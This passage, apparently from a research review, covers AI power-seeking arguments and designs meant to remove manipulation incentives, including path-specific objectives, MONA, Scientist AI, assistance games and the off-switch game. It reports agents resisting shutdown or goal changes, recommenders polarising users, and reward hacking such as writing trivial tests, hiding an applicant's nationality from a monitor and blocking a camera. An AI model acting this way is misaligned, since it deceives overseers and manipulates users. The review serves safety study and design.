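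Caring a little about people may not stop an agent from taking their resources. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, such an agent still takes the resources if it can gain more by using them elsewhere. Thorstad objects that nobody has given good reason to expect this of the agents that developers will build.

The usual reason given for the third claim is that training is imprecise, so an agent may end up caring far too little about people. Thorstad accepts that slight errors are likely, but finds no example large enough to support the claim, and notes that many of the known errors involve very simple systems. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is weak evidence about conduct,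 since the values a model expresses in its answers can differ from those it acts on, but it does count against the idea that such a machine could only interpret its instructions literally.

Thorstad then raises three objections to Turner and colleagues' theorem. The first is that an agent can avoid shutdown without seeking to disempower people. It might stay on to save the whales, for example. Resistance to shutdown helps explain why people could not stop an AI that was already trying to disempower humanity, but not why it would try.

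His second objection is that if the counting argument shows that most robots would resist shutdown, it also shows that the danger would be easy to remove. Suppose the owner of the robot at the dock replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a set of nine connected states that the robot can never leave and in which it only counts different kinds of sheep. There are now twelve final states, and the best one is in Dreamland for three quarters of the possible orders. By the same reasoning as before, most robots would walk into Dreamland and stay there. We could reply that a sensible robot would see no real difference between the nine states, but that reply relies on an assumption about what the robot values, not on counting states.

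The second reply seems right, and it limits what Dreamland proves. An agent's goal may well distinguish between the many things it could do with a house or a planet while ignoring differences between sheep. If so, staying on still offers more outcomes that matter to it. But the argument for this has to start from the kinds of goals agents have, since the number of states in a model depends on how the modeller defines them.

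Finally, Thorstad argues that shuffling an agent's values does not explain its behaviour. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he gives these two options would make him a robber, but that does not show he could easily have become one. Adding the options of blackmailing or murdering her greatly increases the number of shuffles in which he commits a crime, but does not make him any more likely to commit one. Likewise, the 18 orders in which the robot avoids shutdown matter only if its training could easily have produced them.

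Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They acknowledge that designers try to specify good reward functions, but reply that it may still be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Turner has since argued that any prediction of this kind needs assumptions about an AI's psychology, meaning everything that affects how it chooses its next action. The environment determines which plans are available and what each would achieve. If a harmful plan would succeed 99% of the time and a harmless one 90%, the environment fixes that difference of nine percentage points, but whether the agent accepts the lower chance of success depends on how it chooses. Turner also disputes the argument that the danger lies in the plans themselves because most plans that would achieve something very ambitious are harmful. He replies that "most" presupposes some way of sampling plans,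 and an agent that is averse to lying samples them differently from one that is not. He does not conclude that advanced AI will be safe.

Thorstad and those he criticises therefore disagree mainly about how much weight trained agents will give to people compared with everything the agents could gain with power. The theorem includes no premise about this.

### Desires drawn at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what we could predict about an AI's behaviour if its desires were random. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, who chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. He assumes that our best estimate of how much she values a world is the same for every possible world, that our uncertainty around that estimate is symmetric, and that learning how much she values one world tells us nothing about how much she values the others.

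Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two courses of action. But Gallow finds three biases when Sia has more than two options or makes a series of choices.

She is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act with uncertain results averages over good and bad worlds, so its expected utility is less likely to be extreme, and the best option in a menu is usually an extreme one. If Sia's values are normally distributed, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to

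√( Σ P(W)² )

where P(W) is the probability that the act leads to world W. This is 1 for an act with a certain result and about 0.71 for a coin toss between two results. In a choice between one certain act and two coin tosses, all leading to different worlds, she picks the certain act about 37% of the time and each of the others about 32%. Removing humanity might make the future more predictable, but the attempt would depend on how people responded, so the plan as a whole could leave more to chance.

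Her second bias is towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can either choose between prizes a and b with her present desires, or adopt new desires that will make her choose a. If she keeps her desires, she gets whichever of two worlds she now prefers. If she adopts the new ones, she gets a third world. Each of the three is equally likely to be the best by her present standards, so she keeps her desires two times out of three.

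The third bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. If Sia can take prize a today or wait and choose among b, c and d later, a is her favourite of the four with probability 1/4, so she waits with probability 3/4. The same reasoning applies to the robot at the dock. Given any two complete plans, such as "be switched off" and "go to the kitchen", each is equally likely to be the better one, but most of the plans that could turn out best begin by leaving the dock. Gallow and Turner and colleagues agree on this mathematics.

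Gallow denies that a bias towards more choices is a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Roulette opens up more possible plans, so if her desires are random, she is biased towards playing. It is also unclear whether removing people would give her more choices, since other agents constantly present her with new decisions. When a reader asked about a plan that opened up more choices but left more to chance, Gallow replied that he had no idea whether the bias towards choices or the bias against chance would be stronger.

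He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either.

The assumption that Sia's values for different worlds are independent is a weak point, because real agents tend to value similar worlds similarly. An agent that wants more computing power, for example, ranks enormous numbers of worlds in a consistent order and has a much stronger reason to gather resources than Sia does. Gallow invites critics to propose a better distribution over desires. Even with random desires, then, the conclusion about people also depends on which desires count as equally likely and on whether removing people would leave the agent with more or fewer of the options it values.

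Sharadin (2024) raises a more general difficulty in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Bostrom's argument assumes that power or resources "promote" an agent's goals, so it needs an account of promotion. Sharadin considers two kinds of account, one based on probability, and argues that accepting either undermines the alarming conclusion.

### Whether a rational agent must keep its goals

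Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. If an agent has a reason to preserve its goal, anyone who can change that goal is an obstacle. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality gives an agent no such reason.

Suppose the coffee robot's owner offers to replace its goal of making coffee with a goal of making tea, and it agrees. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. The robot would violate this requirement if it kept the goal of making coffee but refused to boil water. Agreeing to the change doesn't violate it, because the robot then no longer has the goal of making coffee. Southan, Ward and Semler distinguish this means-rationality from ends-rationality, which concerns whether an agent has good reasons for its ends. Bostrom's thesis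 appeals only to means-rationality.

An obvious reply is that the robot decides before the change. A commenter on the paper's announcement on LessWrong, an online forum, objected that AI systems may well use their present values to score all future states. An agent that plans like this expects less coffee if it accepts the change, so it resists. Another commenter thought the debate was over words, and that the agents to fear are those that want something in the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder, whether or not we call them rational.

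Two of Everitt and colleagues' gridworld agents suggest that both sides are partly right. Each planned using its current reward function, but only the one that foresaw how a correction would change its behaviour avoided the user. A competent agent therefore need not protect its goals. But an agent can be designed to protect them, and the user is an obstacle to such an agent. The practical question is whether the agents people build will judge the consequences of a goal change by their existing goal. Even if they do not, a person who can switch them off may still be an obstacle.

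### When options can be ranked by power

Tarsney defends part of the convergence thesis with weaker assumptions than those of earlier theorems. His agent moves through a finite decision tree and ends in one of at least three outcomes. Each position gives it a choice of lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Its utilities are random, with no outcome favoured in advance and no pattern ruled out, and it is almost certainly not indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney considers four ways in which one position might give the agent more power than another.

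| A gives more power than B if | A random agent choosing between them |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B does, and others | is more likely to choose A |
| all of B's lotteries lie strictly inside A's range, so that A allows improvement in every direction | chooses A with probability 1 |
| A offers every lottery that B does, and others, once we relabel the outcomes | is at least as likely to choose A |
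| B's lotteries lie strictly inside A's range once we relabel the outcomes | is more likely to choose A |

The first row gives a simple argument for survival. If an agent could always produce the results of its own destruction by doing nothing, then staying alive keeps that lottery over outcomes available and usually adds others.

Gallow objected that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If we define power as an ability to pursue one's ends with no downside, it is bound to be useful, but so is an ability to dance the Macarena with no downside. Tarsney accepts that his first two results are elementary. He replies that they have consequences for behaviour, because an agent that prefers A to B will give something up or take some risk to get A. In the second row, every such agent will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome.

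Real choices seldom fit the table, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what random agents will choose. The proof uses a choice between two positions that give the agent different kinds of control over four outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome and get one of the other three at random. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

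| Agent | Expected utility if it can rule out one outcome | Expected utility if it can boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the others 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the others 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Agents that are easy to please mainly want to avoid the worst outcomes, while agents that are hard to please want a better chance of the best ones. We can't say which position random agents would tend to prefer without knowing which kind is more common.

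This problem largely disappears when an agent has a chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever the agent's goal, no other position serves it better, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Whether the agent should try for it still depends on what it stands to lose. Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and the agent expects a utility of u if it doesn't try. It should try only if its chance of success exceeds u. An agent that already expects 0.9 needs a chance above 90%, while one that expects 0.2 only needs a chance above 20%.

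An agent might also be intrinsically averse to seeking power. Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about the agent's preferences, such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction to power. But developers do know something about the agents they train, and Tarsney does not claim that real agents' goals will be close to random.

His defence is therefore strongest for an AI that could realistically come to control nearly everything. Anyone able to stop such an AI would be an obstacle to almost any goal it had, unless it was already content with what it expected to get. The theorems predict much less in a world of many competing agents, where a bid for power is risky and means giving up other things the agent values. Which of these worlds future agents will face depends on technology and politics, and cannot be worked out from decision theory.

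## Using people as means, and designs that remove the incentive

To find out what a particular agent could gain by changing a particular person, which theorems about random goals do not show, its developers need a model of how the agent's choices affect its score. If some of those effects depend on the person's beliefs, habits or position, the agent may score higher by changing them. The developers may then be able to remove that incentive without specifying what the person should believe or where the person should stand.

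### From the agent's choice, through a person, to its score

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. Decision nodes represent the agent's choices, utility nodes represent what it maximises, and chance nodes represent everything else in the model. An arrow between two nodes means that the first may directly affect the second. An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent knows when it chooses. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use these diagrams in *Agent Incentives* to predict what a system will try to influence. One of their examples is a system that recommends posts to a user and maximises her clicks.

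Suppose that on Monday the system shows the user either calm posts, which leave her opinions moderate, or angry posts, which polarise them. That day she clicks 6 times if the posts are calm and 5 times if they are angry. Over the rest of the week she clicks 40 times if her opinions are moderate and 70 times if they are polarised, because the system can more easily predict what a polarised person will click on.

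| Monday's posts | Clicks if her opinions are moderate | Clicks if her opinions are polarised |
|---|---|---|
| calm | 46 | 76 |
| angry | 45 | 75 |

Calm posts actually earn 46 clicks and angry posts 75, so the system shows angry posts, although she likes them slightly less. The diagram contains two routes from the posts to the clicks:

posts → clicks

posts → opinions → clicks

Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive by imagining that the agent could affect one variable separately from everything else. The agent has such an incentive on a variable X if, whichever optimal policy it follows, there is some alternative decision d for which

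E[score, with X as it would be after d] ≠ E[score]

In the example, the system's best decision is to show angry posts, which get 75 clicks. If it showed angry posts but her opinions stayed as calm posts would have left them, it would get only 45. The system therefore has an instrumental control incentive on her opinions. If its choice of posts didn't affect them, it would have no reason to choose angry ones.

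Everitt and colleagues also prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision to X and on to a utility node. Checking for this path requires no numbers. When the path exists, some numbers would produce the incentive, but the actual ones might not. For example, the system would have no incentive to polarise the user if polarised and moderate people clicked equally often.

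The path has to start at the decision because an agent can benefit from things it cannot cause. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program whose opponent might resign at once. An earlier definition gave the program an incentive over the resignation even if nothing it did could cause one. Similarly, the recommender's clicks depend on the opinions the user held before Monday, but the recommender has no control incentive on those opinions because it cannot change them.

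The test covers removing people as well as using them. A guest's position in the hallway lies on a path from the coffee robot's choice to its score whether the robot shoves her aside or pins her against a door to hold it open. The test cannot compare the strength of two incentives, and its results depend on the diagram being accurate. Developers often know part of the diagram because they designed the objective, but they may have to guess how posts affect opinions.

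Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the recommender's incentive by replacing actual clicks with the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The system then scores calm posts at 46 and angry posts at 45, so it shows calm ones. It is still rewarded for finding posts the user would like. This works only if the model predicts what the original user would do. If its training data come from people whom earlier posts have polarised, it will reward angry posts again. One remedy is to train the model on how many clicks each post gets when the system shows that post on its own.

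### Incentives, intentions and side effects

An agent can have an incentive to control something without intending what happens to it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) roughly defines an agent as intending to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent once that other action was also guaranteed to cause the outcome. For example, someone who waters her plants to make them grow would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway.

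By this definition, the recommender intends to polarise the user. If calm posts were also guaranteed to polarise her, they would get 76 clicks, so the recommender would have no incentive to show angry ones.

Suppose the coffee robot's score is its owner's rating. If it drives fast, the coffee arrives hot, which adds 5 points, but the noise annoys her, which subtracts 1. If it drives slowly, the coffee arrives lukewarm and the robot scores 2. The robot therefore drives fast and scores 4. It has an instrumental control incentive on her annoyance, because it would score 5 if she were not annoyed. But it does not intend to annoy her, because slow driving would only score lower if it were guaranteed to annoy her too.

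Annoying her lowers the robot's score, but other side effects don't affect the score. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. What happens to the car does not affect his payout, so he has no incentive to control it and does not intend to destroy the car.

People often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone, so Ward and colleagues' full definition of intention uses the smallest set of outcomes that would together make another action as good. The definition also depends on what the agent believes. If a man on his way to murder his uncle runs over a pedestrian, not knowing that the pedestrian is his uncle, he has not killed his uncle intentionally.

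They prove that the graphical test for a control incentive also applies to intention. An agent can intend an outcome only if a path leads from its decision through that outcome to its utility. If designers remove every such path through a person's opinions, the agent has no incentive to control those opinions and cannot intend to change them, but it may still change them as a side effect.

Because an AI system's beliefs are hard to read, Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural version. An observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the system changes what it does. This version agrees with the original one if the system always behaves optimally and changes course only when it gains by doing so. They tried it on GPT-4, then a leading language model. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for help and not to self-treat.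 When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin, which suggests that it had intended to get the user to seek help. In another test, GPT-4 was told to make a user say "banana" and that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". It first steered the conversation towards "monkey" as a means of getting the user to say "banana".

The test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Under the test, this would mean that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text described until the user named it, or that naming it changed the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Mentioning an outcome in a prompt to guarantee it may therefore also change other things that affect the model's behaviour.

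### Scoring an action as if the person had not changed

The recommender with a model of the user's original preferences is one case of a more general design. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from what they call delicate state. A part of the world is delicate if a good reward for it is hard to specify and deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example, because designers may disagree about which beliefs are better or think it wrong for a machine to promote any. The law can also be a reason not to write a reward, since it may forbid deliberately moving a market price.

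A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an action that do not pass through the delicate state. The designers choose a default action and estimate how the delicate state would develop after it. They then score each possible action a as follows:

score(a) = expected return if the agent does a while the delicate state develops as it would have after the default action

If showing calm posts is the default, every calculation assumes that the user's opinions stay moderate. Angry posts score 45 and calm posts 46, as before. The agent gains nothing from changing her opinions, but it isn't trying to keep them the same either. This differs from an agent with attainable utility preservation, which loses points for changing what it could achieve.

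Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes her into the river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective scores every plan as if she were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing her and takes the long path.

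If she is already in the river for some other reason, it takes the short path. The researchers tested an agent that acted at random one time in ten. It sometimes pushed her in by accident and then deliberately took the short path. They argue that in many cases we want an agent to adapt to changes like this. But the agent has no reason to help her out of the water, because the objective only removes the incentive to use her and doesn't add any concern for her.

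Designers can set the default by simulating what would happen under a trusted policy, assuming a rule for how the delicate state usually changes, or freezing it at its present value. Planning by the current reward function, one of the proposals against reward tampering, is an example of freezing. Freezing can lose useful predictions. A self-driving car that froze a driver's speed would go back to planning around her as a moving object.

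Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. A population of small neural networks recommended the articles. Users became more likely to return after clicking, and more interested in the topics they were shown. Every ten steps, copies of the best networks replaced the worst. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, since they considered it fine to win loyalty through good service.

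Over 2,000 steps, three versions of the path-specific objective all reduced preference drift compared with ordinary training. Accuracy was similar, loyalty changed at about the same rate, and training took less than 15% longer. But preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users grew to like what they saw. Accurate recommendations caused more because they showed each user the same topics more often.

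The method therefore protects people only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Suppose the recommender finds posts on a subject that fascinates the user, and these earn 8 clicks on Monday but also happen to polarise her. Their path-specific score is 8 + 40 = 48, so the system chooses them over the calm posts, and she ends up as polarised as if it had aimed to polarise her. Farquhar and colleagues say that stability is hard to prove. They think it may be a reasonable assumption for things that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences, but they also describe the case where the content that most interests someone happens to radicalise her.

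To calculate the objective exactly, designers also need to know how many clicks angry posts would earn from a user whose opinions had developed as if she had seen calm ones. They cannot observe this, because nobody can read the angry posts and also have the opinions of someone who did not. Experiments generally cannot identify such quantities, except for effects within a single time step. Designers can calculate them in a simulator or estimate them under further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues point out that even a rough estimate removes the incentive if it does not depend on the agent's action. Designers must also find a way to observe beliefs and make a moral judgement about which parts of a person's life count as delicate.

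### Rewarding only the next step

The recommender gives up a click on Monday to gain 30 later in the week. If it optimised only for Monday's clicks, it would show calm posts. A short horizon therefore removes this incentive, but it also removes the benefit of planning ahead. In *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to keep that benefit by having an overseer look ahead instead.

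ordinary training: maximise reward now + expected future rewards

MONA: maximise reward now + the overseer's approval of the action

The approval reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later, and must not depend on what happens afterwards. An editor might approve Monday's posts because they seem likely to keep readers interested, but must not wait until Sunday and base the approval on the number of clicks. The agent can still learn long plans, as long as each step makes sense to the overseer.

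The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward for undesired behaviour by combining steps that would not earn it separately. They use the definition of instrumental control incentives to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control states and rewards after the current step, but it does have an incentive to control the approval. It could, for example, attach a misleading explanation to the angry posts to win the editor's approval. MONA will also train the system to polarise readers if the editor honestly thinks that is a good idea.

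In the main MONA experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for valid, correct tests, but not for tests that covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write very simple tests that its code could easily pass. It earned a higher measured reward than with MONA, but its code did worse on separate, high-quality tests. Both methods used the same feedback, and the model tried very simple tests under both, but only ordinary training reinforced them.

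In a second experiment, the model had to summarise each loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that knowing the nationality would improve the model's score. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey the nationality in a disguised form that the monitor missed. Under MONA, it did not learn to do this, and it scored about as well as it could without that information.

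Finally, an agent in a gridworld had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. By blocking the camera with one box, it could push in both and collect the reward twice. A MONA agent did not learn to do this, but agents that optimised over longer horizons did. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, though, they could find a horizon at which it performed well without blocking the camera.

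The problem returned in a variant of the loan experiment that broke the rule against using outcomes. The researchers based approval on what happened when a frozen model completed the task, and the model in training learned to pass hidden information to the frozen one. An overseer who consults a prediction market could face the same problem, since traders might notice the hidden information and bet on a high score without saying how the model would get it.

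MONA does not help with manipulation that is rewarded immediately, such as flattery, which can raise the rating of the very reply that contains it. Shorter steps are easier to judge, but a sufficiently capable agent might do serious damage in a single short step. A model could also pursue longer plans because of a character it acquired in some other way. MONA also limits an agent's ability. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant, and an overseer judging moves in advance would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer follow. They advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, because developers could probably still detect and fix reward hacking in those systems.

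### Predicting people without pursuing goals

A more radical design gives the system no goals in the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One generates theories that explain the available data, and the other answers questions by calculating probabilities from those theories. Its developers would train it to explain what people say and do rather than imitate or please them. The paper argues that a system can model agents, including people, without being one. Given a user's history, a Scientist AI could estimate the probability that angry posts would polarise her, but it would have no goal that polarising her would serve.

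But predictions can themselves affect people. Suppose so many voters like to back a winner that whichever candidate the system names as the winner goes on to win. Predicting either candidate would then be accurate, so training for accuracy would not favour the less harmful prediction. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the system does not exist or does not affect anything. The prediction then has no effect on the outcome being predicted, much as a path-specific objective treats the user's opinions as fixed. The disadvantage is that the prediction may be wrong about the real world once people have read it.

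They also want the training objective to be independent of the system's interactions with the world, so that the system cannot improve its score by changing anyone. The objective would have a single best solution, the correct probabilities, and more computing power should bring the system closer to it. They contrast this with evidence that current systems become more prone to deception when developers train them with more computing power.

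One use of the Scientist AI could be as a guardrail for ordinary agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause some specified harm, and blocks the action if the probability is too high. If the limit is 5% and it estimates an 80% chance that Monday's angry posts will polarise the user, it blocks the posts. People still have to decide which harms to list and how much risk to accept, so they still face the difficulty of describing what matters to them. But a mistake in the list only changes which actions the guardrail blocks, and doesn't give it a goal to pursue.

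The proposal is a research plan, and its argument for safety depends on whether developers can train such a system without goals emerging. Even if they succeed and the system has no incentive to manipulate voters, a person or an agent with that incentive could ask it which message would most likely change a voter's mind.

### The case against modelling people

If knowledge of people is dangerous in itself, perhaps some AI systems should do without it. In early 2019 Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models*, urged researchers to put more effort into this possibility. By human models they meant mainly models of how people express and judge what they want, such as a model that predicts whether people will approve of an outcome. Their argument has four main premises:

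- People check an AI system's work with their own judgement, and this check is weaker if the system has a model of that judgement.
- Developers make mistakes, and the worst mistakes become more likely if the system knows what people want and how they react.
- A detailed model of a person might have experiences that matter morally, or might behave as an agent with aims of its own.
- Systems without human models could do enough useful work to justify the research.

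They explain the first premise with an AI that designs a city's transit system. If it knows a lot about transit and nothing about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also knows what impresses people, it may have found a bad design that looks good. Suppose, for example, that one design in ten is good, and that 90% of good designs and 10% of bad ones look good. Then half of the designs that look good are good. If a model of people raises the share of bad designs that look good to 60%, only about 14% of the designs that look good are good.

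But knowing about people should also help the AI design transit for them. If it raises the share of good designs from 10% to 50%, then 60% of the designs that look good are good, even though the bad ones are more impressive. The premise is therefore strongest where knowledge of people adds little to the quality of the work. Even a system with no model of people can end up fooling them, if its developers keep rejecting its designs and adjusting the system until the designs look right. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker, because developers reject designs much less often than a system with a human model tests its own designs.

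Several examples support the second premise. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of an objective, a system meant to solve puzzles will solve them badly, while a system meant to satisfy human preferences will work against them. A good model of human psychology would also help a faulty system deceive its developers. And if a system correctly values what people value, someone could control it by threatening those things. These examples concern only how bad a failure could be, and a system that understands people may fail less often.

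The third premise is more speculative. Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for mistreating morally relevant beings inside a computation, and a simulation of a person seems more likely to be such a being than a simulation of a bridge. Kumar and Garrabrant also think a system engineered to predict people is slightly more likely to contain agents its designers did not plan.

They doubt the fourth premise most. For many useful tasks, the only known descriptions refer to what people want. A transit system, for example, is meant to serve passengers, and even a set of abstract puzzles reveals something about whoever chose them. If a system could prove theorems or design precise materials, people would still have to work out how to use its results to make the future better. Imitating human thought may also work best for some tasks. They conclude that designers should decide early whether to model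 people, and then either do it very well or not at all.

*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) records Garrabrant discussing the argument with Rohin Shah, who later worked on MONA. Shah's main objection was that avoiding human models means giving up a valuable form of oversight. If people judge how a system reasons as well as what it produces, the system will probably learn about them from their judgements. If they judge only the results, the system may reach those results by reasoning that nobody would have approved. Shah also thought that a system's ignorance of people would not protect them for long if the system was highly capable and had goals, since it might seek resources and would then have a reason to learn about the people who hold them.

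Garrabrant's reason had changed by then. He now emphasised that it may be easier to recognise and forbid all reasoning about people than to separate harmless reasoning about people from manipulation. He argued that the risks of avoiding human models were different in kind and deserved attention, but he did not claim that this approach was safer overall. He and Shah agreed that it was unlikely to work, though Garrabrant was much more pessimistic about the alternatives. They also agreed that tasks differ in how much modelling of people they require. Shah favoured steering AI towards work that requires little, such as physics and engineering, and away from sales and marketing.

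Kumar and Garrabrant warned that training on text and video made by people was much more likely to produce human models than training in a computer-generated world. Developers of the leading systems have since trained language models on enormous amounts of human text. Avoiding human models is no longer a realistic option for these systems. A language model that works only on physics still has whatever it learned about people, so restricting its tasks does not give the protection that Garrabrant had in mind.

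The argument still applies to specialised systems that learn from scientific data or simulations. The point about independent checks also applies to language models. When a system understands its readers, a persuasive explanation from it is weak evidence that its work is good. Checking a proof by computer or physically testing a bridge design provides evidence that does not depend on how persuasive the system is.

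Developers can also withhold information about particular people from a model, even if they cannot remove what it has learned about people in general. Without that information, the therapy model that Williams and colleagues trained could not have singled out the users who rewarded harmful advice. This protection is weaker in long conversations, because people reveal more about themselves as they write.

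## Agents that are unsure what people want

Path-specific objectives and MONA remove some of an agent's reasons to influence people, but they don't give it a reason to let people decide. As Clark accepts, an agent has such a reason if it is unsure of its own objective and can learn more about it from people's behaviour. The engineer who could halt an agent's plan was useful when she caught enough failures. If the agent is also unsure what she wants, her decisions can be useful even when its plans always work, because it may be carrying out a plan she doesn't want.

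### A game with one shared objective

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what a person wants by watching how she acts. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes two flaws in building a helpful robot this way. First, if the robot's owner wants coffee and it adopts her reward function as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself. It should instead maximise her reward, whatever that turns out to be. Second, the method assumes that she acts efficiently, as if nobody were watching. Someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows the robot where she keeps the spare coffee, or what to do about a pot left on the hot plate.

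They propose a game for two players, now usually called an assistance game:

- At each time step t, the robot takes an action a and the person takes an action b.
- Both receive the same reward, R(s, a, b; θ), where θ describes what she wants.
- She knows θ. The robot starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values.

Both players try to maximise

E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ; θ) ]

The robot's score in this game is the person's actual reward, not her report of it, so the robot would not raise its score by typing a 10 into her tablet. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) states the design as three principles: the robot's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

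The robot learns from each action by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | b) ∝ P(θ) · P(b | s, θ)

Dragan also counts orders and physical corrections as evidence of this kind.

The person also benefits when the robot learns, so she has a reason to teach it. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person and a robot make office supplies. She values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, and the robot initially considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.

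| She makes | The robot infers | The robot makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| two paperclips, the best choice if she were alone | θ is above 0.5, and 0.75 on average | 90 paperclips | 1.04 + 46.8 = 47.84 |
| one of each | θ is about 0.5 | 50 of each | 1 + 50 = 51 |

She gives up 0.04 points of her own output to gain 3.2 from the robot's. One of each is her better choice when θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554. A passive observer who assumed she was simply doing what is best would be wrong, because she has adapted her behaviour to being watched.

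An earlier model of assistance treated the person as part of the environment, so it could not represent her reason to teach the robot. In the assistance game, she is a second decision-maker. This makes the calculations harder, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies reduces to a problem with a single decision-maker, in which the robot needs to remember only its current beliefs about θ. They do not assume that real people and robots would coordinate on that pair.

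### Whether to leave the switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the idea to a robot that can disable its own off switch. The robot can carry out its plan at once, without asking the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the plan and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the coffee robot is thinking of clearing the papers off its owner's desk. It believes that this is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If she always decides correctly, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth

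0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

| The robot | She never errs | She errs 10% of the time | She errs 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| clears the desk at once | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| waits for her decision | 6 | 5 | 1 |

Waiting is best as long as e is below 0.4. If the owner is reliable, the robot's expected score is 6 points when she can use the switch and 2 when she cannot. Her power to switch the robot off is therefore a resource worth 4 points to it, whereas it would be an obstacle to an agent with a settled goal.

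The last column shows why the robot has to model her as someone who acts on what she wants. If she errs half the time, her decision is unrelated to the value of the plan, and she might as well be a random event in the robot's environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that models her this way never gains by waiting.

They prove that if she is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If U is the value of the plan to her, the gain from waiting is

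min( E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) )

In the example, this is the smaller of 6 and 4. It is above zero whenever the robot thinks the plan might be good and might be bad, even if it is nearly sure which. But a nearly sure robot tolerates very little human error. If it gives the plan a probability p of being good, where p is at least one half, and the stakes are still 10 points either way, it waits only if

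e < 1 − p

The robot defers to her only if she is wrong less often than it would be acting on its own judgement. At p = 0.99, it bypasses anyone who errs more than 1% of the time. That can be the right design. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where the car should not give the child an off switch.

They also consider a person who errs mainly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and π(U) is the probability that she allows a plan worth U, the gain from waiting becomes

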